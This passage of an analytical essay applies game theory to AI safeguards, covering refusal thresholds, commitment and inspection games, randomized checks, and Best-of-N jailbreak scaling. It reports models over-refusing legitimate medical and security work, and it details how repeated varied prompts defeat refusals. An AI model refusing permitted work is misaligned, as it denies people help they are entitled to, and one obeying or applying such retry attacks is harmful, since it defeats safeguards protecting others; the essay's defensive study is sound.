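|---|---|---|
| Zero failures, then maximum help | A definition of every harmful conversation | No, because it sometimes fails |
| Weighted score | The weight λ | Yes, if λ is above 5.3% |
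| Prior on malice | The share of malicious sessions, b and h | Yes, if h = 1000b and fewer than about 1.8% of sessions are malicious |

### Why a fallback model can make a defender stricter

The threshold rule assumes that the defender answers fully or gives nothing. Fable 5 takes a middle option by handing flagged requests to a less capable model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker model gives honest users 80% of the benefit and attackers 10% of the help. Using it instead of the stronger model loses 0.2b of benefit when the user is honest and avoids 900b of harm when he is malicious. The defender should switch to the weaker model when p exceeds 0.2/900.2, or about 0.02%, and refuse outright only when p exceeds 0.8/100.8, or about 0.8%.

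At a prior of 0.05%, the defender should now send every request in this area to the weaker model, although it would answer them all if its only alternative were to refuse. When a false alarm does less harm, the defender can act on much weaker suspicion. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 is consistent with this. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company diverted almost all biology questions to an older model and accepted many false alarms.

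The calculation holds only if the fallback works. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model through Anthropic's developer interface. They logged 1,945 refusals and found no sign that another model had taken over any of those questions, so those refusals lost all of b.

### Who bears the cost of strictness

All of these approaches need a measure of how much help honest users receive, and that measure depends on which honest users the developer includes. Pfister and colleagues got very different results for most defences when they replaced ordinary prompts with harmless ones they had written to resemble attacks. They advise developers to collect requests from their own application, because some applications, such as IT support, may receive many more suspicious-looking messages than a general chatbot.

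The share of honest sessions assumed to be borderline can change which defence scores higher. For example, a strict defence might stop 95% of attackers and a lenient one 90%. Both let 99% of ordinary sessions finish, but the strict one lets through only 60% of borderline sessions, compared with 90% for the lenient one. With λ = 0.5, the strict defence scores higher if 1% of honest sessions are borderline (0.968 against 0.945), but the lenient defence scores higher if 30% are (0.932 against 0.912).

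Counting blocked requests can also miss some of the ways a defense harms honest users. When Pfister and colleagues put strong defensive instructions into a model's system prompt, its answers became noticeably shorter and changed in content, even for requests it didn't refuse.

Fable 5 shows that an average can differ greatly from one group's experience. Anthropic said at launch that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Okonkwo and colleagues found that it refused 17.4% of questions in a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the exam questions and none of the rare-disease cases. Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Of the 258 exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models.

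Anthropic revised the biology safeguards in August, and its tests showed about 85% fewer diversions to the weaker model. Near-total refusal of medical questions was never typical across the industry, either. *HealMed* (2026), which tested models on medical questions in nine languages, found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash none. But even rare refusals can be concentrated among particular users. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused only 1.6%, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice.

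Security workers have a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and zero for analysing logs. Vague and deflecting answers count as refusals here, and the models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to today's refusal rates. They are more useful for showing that the models refused most often when the work required the vocabulary of attackers.

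The models refused 11.6% of students' requests that didn't mention authorization, but 21.8% of those in which students said they had it. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the latter requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The threshold rule could justify some of these extra refusals, because anyone can claim to be authorized, and the claim raises p if attackers make it more often than honest users do. Proof of identity that attackers can't easily fake would lower p.

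Refusals also hurt companies when frustrated customers leave. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). But the harm to someone who abandons a diagnosis or leaves a server exposed may never appear in the company's accounts, so a developer that counts only lost business will set b too low.

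### Planning for the worst case or the average

The best argument for planning for the worst case is that attackers choose which conversations to have. La Malfa and colleagues construct a monitor whose error rate on typical conversations can be made arbitrarily small, yet an attacker defeats it every time by choosing a conversation it misclassifies. The prior share of malicious users is also hard to know, and a wrong estimate can turn a gain into a loss. If 0.2% of users are malicious instead of the assumed 0.05%, answering everyone in the earlier example loses about 1.0b per request instead of gaining 0.5b. The share can also change, since a lenient policy may attract more attackers.

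Worst-case planning can also protect honest users. A policy that refuses every question about rare metabolic diseases may barely reduce average helpfulness, because few people ask about them. But the policy would score zero under La Malfa and colleagues' criterion if some users needed only those questions answered.

The case for averages is that real defences fail and developers still have to choose among them. A zero-failure rule rejects a system that fails once in a million attempts along with one that fails every time. It also ignores how much an attacker gains. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use models without safeguards, so a refusal may hinder only the people defending a computer system. The harm h should count only what the attacker couldn't easily have got elsewhere. That may be little for routine security work, but Constantin reports that Anthropic found in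 tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker significant help unavailable from other sources.

A developer can combine the two views by measuring Q against the strongest attacker it can find, measuring R separately for each group of honest users, and then weighing the results. It can also keep something close to a zero-failure rule for the few subjects where h is enormous. Anthropic's August revision moved in this direction. Fable 5 now answers far more everyday health questions, but its safeguards still bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, even by legitimate researchers.

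## What does the defender gain by committing to a policy first?

The threshold rule for refusing takes the share of malicious users as given, but a policy can also change how many people attack. Someone who expects to be checked and penalized may not try. For this to work, he has to believe that the defender will keep checking after the attacks stop, when the checks look like a waste of money. A defender can convince him by committing to its policy in advance.

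### Checking half of all sessions

An invented example shows the value of commitment. In each session, the attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender decides whether to run a deep check, which reduces the defender's payoff by 1 because of computing power and delays. If an attack goes unchecked, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 4. A check catches every attack, and a caught attacker loses 4, for instance because he loses his account. The table gives the defender's payoff first.

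| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks | −1, −4 | −1, 0 |
| Defender doesn't check | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the defender always checks, nobody attacks, so the defender should stop checking, which makes attacking worthwhile again. The Nash equilibrium therefore uses mixed strategies. When the defender checks with probability p, an attack has an expected payoff of 4(1 − p) − 4p = 4 − 8p. Staying away yields 0, so the attacker is indifferent at p = ½. When the attacker attacks with probability q, the defender loses 1 by checking and an average of 10q by not checking, so it is indifferent at q = 10%. In equilibrium, the defender checks half the time, the attacker attacks 10% of the time, and the defender loses an average of 1 per session.

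Now suppose the defender commits to checking half of all sessions, and the attacker knows it. His average payoff from attacking is still 0, so he has no reason to prefer it to staying away. If he stays away, the defender's only loss is the 0.5 per session from checking. The defender checks as often as before, so its whole gain comes from the attacks that no longer happen. A defender that hasn't committed can't get this result. Once the attacker stays away, it does better by dropping the checks and avoiding the 0.5 loss, and an attacker who foresees this will attack.

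The gain depends on the penalty. If a caught attack costs the attacker c instead of 4, the defender has to check with probability 4/(4 + c) to make attacks pointless, and it loses that same amount per session. Without commitment it loses 1 for any positive penalty, because the attacker's 10% depends only on the defender's own costs. Commitment is therefore worth

1 − 4/(4 + c) = c/(4 + c).

The defender's gain from committing is 0.5 when c = 4, 0.2 when c = 1, and zero when c = 0. If the attacker loses nothing when caught (c = 0), an attack is never worse than staying away, so the defender can remove the incentive only by checking every session. The defender's loss is then 1, the same as in the Nash equilibrium. This matters for chat models because an attacker who is refused often loses only the time it takes to write another message. Closing accounts raises c, but only a little if new accounts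 are cheap.

Honest users also change the calculation. Suppose only 8% of sessions come from people who would attack if it benefited them. Each check lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and prevents an expected loss of at most 0.8, so without commitment the defender never checks. All the would-be attackers then attack, and the defender loses an average of 0.8 per session. Committing to check half of all sessions deters them and reduces the average loss to 0.5, even though each check still loses more than it directly prevents. If would-be attackers account for less than 5% of sessions, the defender loses less by never checking.

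False alarms make deterrence harder because a would-be attacker who behaves honestly still risks the penalty of 4. If a check wrongly closes one honest account in ten, the defender has to check about 53% of sessions to deter him. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyses inspections with false alarms and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure in advance still leads the other side to comply.

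### Ties go to the leader

The best commitment and the follower's best response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. For a mixed strategy x of the leader, let BR(x) be the set of the follower's best responses. The leader's equilibrium payoff is

max over x of max over j in BR(x) of u(x, j),

where u(x, j) is the leader's expected payoff when it plays x and the follower plays j. The second maximum contains a tie-breaking rule, under which a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader likes best. Game theorists call this version the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the weak version, ties go against the leader.

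Without this rule, there may be no best commitment. Columbia University's *Lecture Note 16 Stackelberg Games* describes an inspection game in which the follower stops cheating only if the leader inspects more than 10% of the time. No rate above 10% is best, because a slightly lower one also stops the cheating and gives the leader a higher payoff. In the invented example, checking 51% of sessions gives an attack a payoff of −0.08 and lowers the defender's payoff by 0.51. Checking 50.1% lowers it by 0.501, and the defender can bring the reduction as close to 0.5 as it likes. Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is shorthand for checking slightly more than 50% of sessions.

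Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, point to security games in which constraints on the defender's choices can prevent it from inducing the response it wants by slightly changing its strategy. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) reports that a leader who wrongly expects ties to be broken in its favour can lose an arbitrarily large amount.

### One linear program per response

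Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, trace the theory of computing these commitments to work by Conitzer and Sandholm, published in 2006. Their method uses linear programs, problems in which one maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and which computers solve quickly. For each follower action j, the leader solves one program:

maximize u(x, j), subject to action j paying the follower at least as much as every other action,

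where x ranges over all mixed strategies. Each program gives the best commitment that leads the follower to choose that action. The leader then compares the answers and takes the highest.

The inspection example requires two linear programs, one for each choice the attacker can make. To get the attacker to attack, the defender maximizes −p − 10(1 − p) subject to p ≤ ½, and its best payoff is −5.5. To get the attacker to stay away, the defender maximizes −p subject to p ≥ ½, and its best payoff is −0.5. The second payoff is higher, so the defender commits to p = ½.

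The method is impractical for whole conversations because the follower has too many possible actions. An attacker who picks one of 1,000 messages in each of five turns has 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and even more strategies if his choices depend on the replies. The defender also needs to know what the attacker wants. When the leader faces several possible kinds of follower, the problem is NP-hard (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*), which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation in every case. A company facing fraudsters, hobbyists and spies can't expect to compute its best policy this way, but it can use small games to see which kinds of commitment help.

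### From arms control to airports

*Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces inspection games to the study of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. The survey treats leadership as a natural part of the subject because an inspector can announce a strategy and commit to it. The inspected party can't do the same, since a government can hardly announce how often it plans to violate a treaty it has signed.

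The game theorist Maschler introduced this form of leadership in 1966. His inspector commits to a random device with verifiable odds, such as a roulette wheel, which decides in each period whether to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains that a party indifferent between obeying and cheating then obeys, just as the attacker in the invented example stays away. If the party cheated instead, the inspector could slightly raise the odds of inspection.

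Von Stengel extends the analysis to an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods, against an opponent who sees each inspection as it happens. In an example with two periods and one inspection, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds, while the violator loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5 if it is caught. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should use the inspection in the first period with probability ⅓. A violator who acts in that period then gains ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ on average. Waiting also gains the violator ⅓ on average, because with probability ⅓ the inspection has been used and a violation in the second period can't be caught. The inspector loses ⅓ on average with commitment, since the violator waits, and ⅔ without it.

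In the general game, the violator obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then violates whenever he gains from it. A chat company that allowed itself a fixed number of deep checks per session would have the same weakness if attackers could detect each check, because they would wait until the checks ran out. Von Stengel's inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier violations succeeded, since his best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. A defender that can't tell which of its past answers did harm could use the same kind of strategy.

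Two security programs later put the idea into practice. ARMOR randomizes road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to flights. Both treat the security force as the leader, on the assumption that attackers watch the patrols before choosing a target.

### When the players' interests are exactly opposed

In a zero-sum game, committing first gets the defender no better result than its minimax strategy, which minimizes the attacker's best possible result. In the earlier game with two checks, an attacker who knows the odds picks whichever attack succeeds more often, so the defender does best by committing to the mix that makes both attacks equally successful. The defender already uses this mix in the Nash equilibrium, so the attacker still succeeds 30% of the time.

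The defender loses nothing by revealing the odds in its policy, provided that it keeps each random draw secret and the attacker can't retry until it gets a favorable one. Commitment therefore has no extra value in La Malfa and colleagues' game, which scores only attacks.

### Stackelberg and Nash strategies in security games

A leader can gain by committing to an action that would otherwise never be worth taking. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, action A always pays the leader 1 more than action B, so without commitment the leader plays A. The follower responds by going left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing each action half the time, the follower does equally well going left or right. Assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, it goes right. The leader then gets 3 when it plays A and 2 when it plays B, or 2.5 on average.

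A defender that doesn't know whether attackers can see its strategy faces a dilemma, because the best strategy to commit to may be a poor choice against an attacker who hasn't seen it. Korzhyk and colleagues study when this dilemma disappears in security games, where the attacker picks one target and the defender spreads limited resources over the targets. In these games, protecting the target that is attacked always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

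They prove that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if a resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of the group. The defender can then play a Stackelberg strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. The Los Angeles patrols meet the condition because each resource covers one target at a time. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours and can't cover only some of the flights in one. When the resources are also interchangeable and can each protect any single target, the defender has only one such strategy, except in special cases where a fully protected target gives the attacker exactly his equilibrium payoff.

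The result concerns only strategies, so the payoffs can still differ. In the inspection example, which has a different structure, the defender also checks half the time in both cases, but it loses 0.5 with commitment and 1 without it.

The match can fail when the attacker hits several targets at once. In another of the researchers' examples, the defender can protect one target and the attacker hits two.

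| Target | Defender's payoff if attacked (protected / unprotected) | Attacker's payoff (protected / unprotected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −2 | 5 / 6 |
| 2 | −9 / −10 | 2 / 4 |
| 3 | 0 / −1 | 1 / 3 |

The attacker hits two targets, and target 1 is always one of them. An attack on target 2 is disastrous for the defender, and protection barely reduces the damage. Without commitment, the defender takes the attacks as given and protects target 1, where protection saves the most. The attacker hits targets 1 and 2, and the defender loses 10. A defender that can commit splits its protection equally between targets 1 and 2, which lowers target 2's value to the attacker to 3, the same as target 3's. If the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favour, he hits targets 1 and 3, and the defender loses 2.

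In simulated games with a single attack, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg strategy was almost always a Nash strategy, even when the condition on groups did not hold. When the attacker could make several attacks, it was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of games. A person who pursues several harmful goals in parallel sessions looks more like an attacker with several attacks. The example also gives a reason to guard the most dangerous subjects heavily even if the safeguards do little against a serious attack, since visible protection may lead attackers to choose other targets.

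### Attackers who see only a sample

No chat company publishes the exact probabilities in its safeguards, so an attacker has to estimate them from experience. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who observes N of the leader's moves, takes the observed frequencies as the leader's strategy and plays a best response to them.

The best commitment does badly against such a follower. Muthukumar and Sahai prove this for games in which the leader has two actions, its best commitment is mixed, and its payoff drops suddenly if the follower switches to another response. Once N is large enough, the leader's expected payoff stays below the Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount, however large N grows. More data makes the follower's errors smaller, but at a point of indifference even the smallest error can change the follower's response.

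In the inspection example, suppose the defender checks each session with 50% probability. An attacker who watches 25 sessions sees fewer than 13 checks half the time, and then expects to gain by attacking. The defender loses 0.5 when the attacker stays away and 5.5 when he attacks. The average loss is 3, three times the defender's loss in the Nash equilibrium. The next table gives the average loss for other policies, assuming that watching does not reduce the attacker's payoff and that each session is checked independently.

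| Share of sessions checked | Attacker has seen 25 sessions | Attacker has seen 101 sessions | Attacker knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 1.22 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The defender can address this by checking somewhat more often than the standard Stackelberg commitment requires, with a wider margin when attackers have seen less. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this approach works in general if the leader moves its commitment slightly into the region where the follower clearly prefers the desired response. When the number of observations N is large enough, the shortfall from the Stackelberg payoff shrinks at nearly the rate of 1/√N. In random security games with five targets, these robust commitments did much better on average than the standard one, even with very many observations.

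The same researchers show that the most a defender can gain over the Stackelberg payoff from the attacker's confusion also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so a defender that many people probe can't gain much this way. In zero-sum games, the attacker's misjudgment can't hurt the defender, because a mistaken attacker can't do better than a well-informed one. The defender should therefore keep its original commitment in those games.

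### Attackers who don't choose the best response

Even an attacker who knows the odds may choose badly, or may want something the defender hasn't thought of, such as the fun of breaking a system. The quantal response model describes such attackers by giving every action some probability, with better actions more likely. In its usual form, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's payoff and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better action.

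In the inspection example, an attacker with λ = 1 attacks half the time when the defender checks half the time, and the defender again loses 3. The defender's best policy against this attacker is to check about 87% of sessions and lose about 0.93. Checking every session loses 1, so deterrence helps little against attackers who respond weakly to incentives.

Gan and colleagues let the follower choose any action whose payoff is within δ of his best and assume he picks the one worst for the leader, so they don't have to guess how he errs. In the inspection example, the defender must then make attacking at least δ worse for the attacker than staying away, so it checks with probability ½ + δ/8. If δ = 0.8, it checks 60% of sessions and loses 0.6. In almost all games, the leader's loss compared with the Stackelberg payoff is at most proportional to δ when δ is small. However, the best robust commitment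 is NP-hard even to approximate closely.

### What *Pure or Unstable* proves

The danger at the point of indifference can also arise in games other than inspections. Bulinski and colleagues call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The gap is the difference in the leader's payoff. In the inspection example, the attacker does equally well by attacking when the defender checks half the time, so the equilibrium is unstable with a gap of 5.5 − 0.5 = 5.

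Their main theorem concerns games with finitely many actions. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure (one action, without randomizing) or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, the optimal commitment is, with probability one, either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

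In the proof, the leader's strategies that make a given response the follower's best form a region with flat sides, and the optimal commitment lies at a corner of one of these regions. If that corner is a mixed strategy, it also lies on the boundary of another response's region, so the follower is indifferent between the two responses. The leader would be indifferent as well only if two weighted sums of its random payoffs were exactly equal, which has probability zero.

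A further theorem bounds the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and the gap is at most Δ. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn uniformly between −W and W, this probability is at most a constant times Δ/W. Mixed optimal commitments with small gaps are therefore rare when the stakes are large, but large gaps aren't necessarily common, because the optimal commitment may often be pure.

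In almost all games, a leader can still get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg payoff with a nearby strategy that gives the follower a strict reason to cooperate, so the theorems don't show that randomizing is a mistake. But the leader shouldn't get too close to the exact Stackelberg strategy, because a follower who chooses slightly imperfectly can then hurt it badly.

"Almost all" also leaves out zero-sum games, since randomly drawn payoffs are never exactly opposed. These games matter here, and every strong Stackelberg equilibrium in them is stable. The theorems also draw the payoffs for each pair of strategies separately, but in the game tree of a conversation, many pairs lead to the same transcript and so to the same payoffs. The theorems give strong reason for concern about mixed refusal policies, but they don't establish whether any particular policy is unstable.

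### Is a deployed model committed?

All of this assumes that the defender will do what it announced. That assumption nearly holds for a chat company within a session, because the company doesn't redesign its safeguards between turns.

Over months, the company can change any of them, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026. A policy that works as a deterrent is especially easy to abandon. In the inspection example, a defender that reviewed its records would find it had run thousands of checks and caught nobody. Stopping the checks would save 0.5 per session until attackers noticed.

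Reputation can partly replace a binding promise. Muthukumar and Sahai recount economists' finding that a patient player who faces a long series of short-lived opponents can earn a reputation for playing its Stackelberg strategy. A chat company is in this position because it stays in business while individual attackers come and go and share what they learn. But its reputation depends on what outsiders can see. OpenAI's published rule on repeated high-risk requests is visible to anyone who breaks it, while a silent check that never leads to a penalty deters nobody. Frequent updates also make attackers' past observations less useful, so a company that relies on deterrence needs a wider margin after each change.

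A company can commit to a rule for changing its safeguards, as Majumdar and Chavan's defender does with its repair rate. It should not promise to leave them alone, because new weaknesses will turn up. If attackers believe that the company will close every new gap within weeks, they can expect only a few weeks of use from a technique that took months to find.

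## When does randomizing help the defender?

In the inspection example, random checks helped because a caught attacker faced a penalty. An attacker loses little from a refusal alone, so how much randomizing helps depends on what the defender randomizes and how many times the attacker can try.

### Checks, changes and sampling noise

A defender can randomize in three ways. It can choose at random which requests get an expensive safeguard, such as a large classifier or a human reviewer. It can randomly change the incoming message, for instance by altering a few characters before the model reads it. It can also randomly change the defence itself, for instance by switching between classifiers.

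The third source of randomness is sampling noise. A chat model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of noise, and at temperature zero the model picks the most likely word every time. Developers use sampling noise to vary the replies, not to stop attackers, and it gives an attacker a reason to repeat a refused request.

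### Why a game with nothing hidden needs no randomness

In a finite zero-sum game where both players see every move, as in Han and Zhu's model, some deterministic policy guarantees the defender as much as any randomized one. At its last decision, the defender knows the payoff each option leads to. Choosing at random gives it an average of those payoffs, which can't exceed the best one, so it loses nothing by always taking the best option. By backward induction, the same holds for every earlier decision.

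Refusing at random doesn't help for a similar reason under the threshold rule for requests that could come from honest users or attackers. Answering with probability r gives r times the expected payoff of always answering, so the defender does best by always answering when that payoff is positive and always refusing when it is negative.

In a zero-sum game, randomizing can help the defender only if it must act without knowing what the attacker will do, and the attacker doesn't know what the defender has chosen. This usually happens because the defender can't run every check on every message, so it has to choose which checks to run and can hide that choice from the attacker.

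### Two routes and one check

An invented zero-sum game shows how randomizing can help the defender. The attacker has two routes to harmful help, worth 4 and 1 to him. The defender can check only one route per request and must choose it before knowing which one the attacker will take. A check always stops an attack on the route it covers.

If the defender always checks route 1, the attacker takes route 2 and the defender loses 1. If the defender checks route 1 with probability c and route 2 otherwise, the attacker gains 4(1 − c) on average from route 1 and c from route 2. Both equal 0.8 when c = 0.8. With a lower c the attacker gains more from route 1, and with a higher c he gains more from route 2, so the least the defender can lose on average is 0.8, a fifth less than it loses by always checking route 1.

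The right mix also depends on what the attacker wants. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender's payoffs differ among them. A defender that minimizes the attacker's best payoff protects each target with probability 1/3, while one that maximizes its own worst-case payoff protects them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The second mix makes sense for a company that knows which leaks would hurt it most but knows little about what attackers want.

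### A free retry removes the gain

Now give the attacker one free retry. The defender draws a new check for the second request with the same probability c, and the game ends at the first success. Suppose the attacker tries route 1 and then, if that fails, route 2. The first try is worth 4(1 − c). It fails with probability c, and the second try then succeeds with probability c and is worth 1, so the total is

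4(1 − c) + c².

This falls steadily as c rises, from 1.44 at c = 0.8 to 1 at c = 1. At c = 1, the attacker can't get more than 1 by trying the routes in any order, so the defender should always check route 1 and gains nothing from mixing.

A defender that can tell a second try from a first can reduce its loss slightly, to about 0.99, by checking route 1 with probability 16/17 on the first try and 4/5 on the second.

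Randomizing regains its full benefit if getting caught ends the attack, because the attacker can't try again after a failed first attempt. The defender goes back to checking route 1 for 80% of requests and loses 0.8. If getting caught ends the attack only half the time, and the defender uses the same odds on both tries, it should check route 1 about 86% of the time and lose about 0.92. Random checks therefore help most when the defender also blocks sessions or accounts.

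### The retry formula

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. To limit an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 10% chance overall, the defender has to keep the chance per attempt down to about 0.01%.

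The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. When attempts tend to fail for a shared reason, such as a classifier that flags the topic, the formula overestimates how much retrying helps. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. The formula also fits attempts in new sessions better than turns within one session, where the chance of success changes as the conversation goes on.

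Repetition can also help the defender. If the defender checks a random 10% of requests, an attacker who sends 20 harmful ones has only a 12% chance of avoiding every check. But this helps only if catching one request has consequences for the attacker's other requests.

### A fresh draw for each request or one per user

The defender can draw once for each user and keep the result, instead of drawing again for every request. The table gives the defender's expected loss in the two-route game when the attacker knows the odds, uses one account and can always try again after a failure.

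| Policy | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check route 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Check route 1 with 80% probability, fresh draw per request | 0.80 | 1.44 | 3.57 |
| Check route 1 with 80% probability, one draw kept per user | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

With fresh draws, the attacker can keep trying the valuable route until he finds it unguarded, and his expected gain after k attempts is 4(1 − 0.8ᵏ). With a kept draw, repeating a failed route is useless, but he can infer from the failure that the other route is open, so he always succeeds by his second attempt. Further attempts add nothing. The kept draw is worse for the defender than fresh draws over two attempts but far better over ten, although always checking route 1 beats both.

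Keeping the same draw for each account protects less when the attacker opens new accounts, because each one comes with a new draw. With two accounts and three attempts, the attacker's expected gain rises from 1.6 to 2.08. Keeping the draw can also hurt honest users, because someone wrongly refused will get the same refusal each time they ask, whereas a fresh draw might let the request through.

### Best-of-N attacks

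In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent random variations of a harmful request until one worked or the budget ran out. This method doesn't learn from refusals, so it is weaker than an attacker who both varies his messages and adapts to the replies. On 159 harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, running the attack with 100 variations cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still fail often when an attacker retries.

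Sampling noise explains only part of this. With 500 attempts on each of three models, varying the text succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeating the plain request. At temperature zero, plain repetition gained almost nothing. Removing the noise would therefore stop attackers from succeeding by repetition, but an attacker who changes his message would still get a new chance. The noise still matters once he has found a message that works, because such messages worked again only about 20% of the time. If every such message had exactly a 20% chance on each try, five repeats would succeed at least once 67% of the time.

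Hughes and colleagues also found a regular pattern. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts N:

−log(success rate) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Using results from the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final success rates, at up to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

This decline is slower than the retry formula suggests, because under the formula the failure rate shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by looking at each harmful request separately. Every request followed the formula, but p varied widely among requests, and a few very hard ones made the average failure rate fall more slowly.

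Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests succeed but only 9.5% of the hard ones do, for an overall rate of about 55%. Putting the average chance of about 5% into the formula gives 99.4% instead.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of requests with a small p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. The exception, Llama 3 8B, is consistent with this result. The attack's average failure rate on it fell faster than a power law because the attack broke the model on every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall.

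### Predicting success from a small test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of p to predict what a larger budget would achieve. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter α, which describes how common hard requests are. If A is the success rate after n attempts, the predicted rate after N attempts is

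1 − (1 − A)(n/N)^α.

For example, a 60% success rate after 100 attempts and α = 0.4 give a prediction of 84% after 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

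The Beta assumption doesn't always hold. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests but only rarely for many others. No single Beta curve could fit this pattern.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenges the power law itself. He gives each variation of a request its own chance of success,

p = e^(−α − η/T),

with a maximum of 1. Here α is a barrier that depends on the request (unrelated to Feng and colleagues' α), η is a second barrier that depends on the variation, and T is the temperature. Repeating one variation keeps the same η, so a bad variation stays bad, while a new variation draws a new η. Biroli's model predicts that the failure rate eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. His fits to at most 100 variations predicted results at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues had also found that their power law underestimated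 success on the most vulnerable models.

The model can be used to estimate how much a defender could gain by reducing sampling noise. If η has an exponential distribution with rate β, the average chance of success per attempt at temperature T is approximately e^(−α) × βT/(1 + βT). With Biroli's fitted values for a typical request, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut this chance by about 47% for Llama-3.1-8B but only about 22% for Gemma-2-9B. An attacker could make up for either cut with at most about twice as many attempts. Biroli tested only small open models, and mostly added noise to their internal representation of the text, which a customer of a chat service can't do.

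### Randomized classifiers, for and against

The longest-running dispute about random defences concerns image classifiers. An attacker changes an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing the image. It proves that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better. On a standard set of small images, the paper's mixture labelled 55% correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomize and shows that approximate equilibria then always exist.

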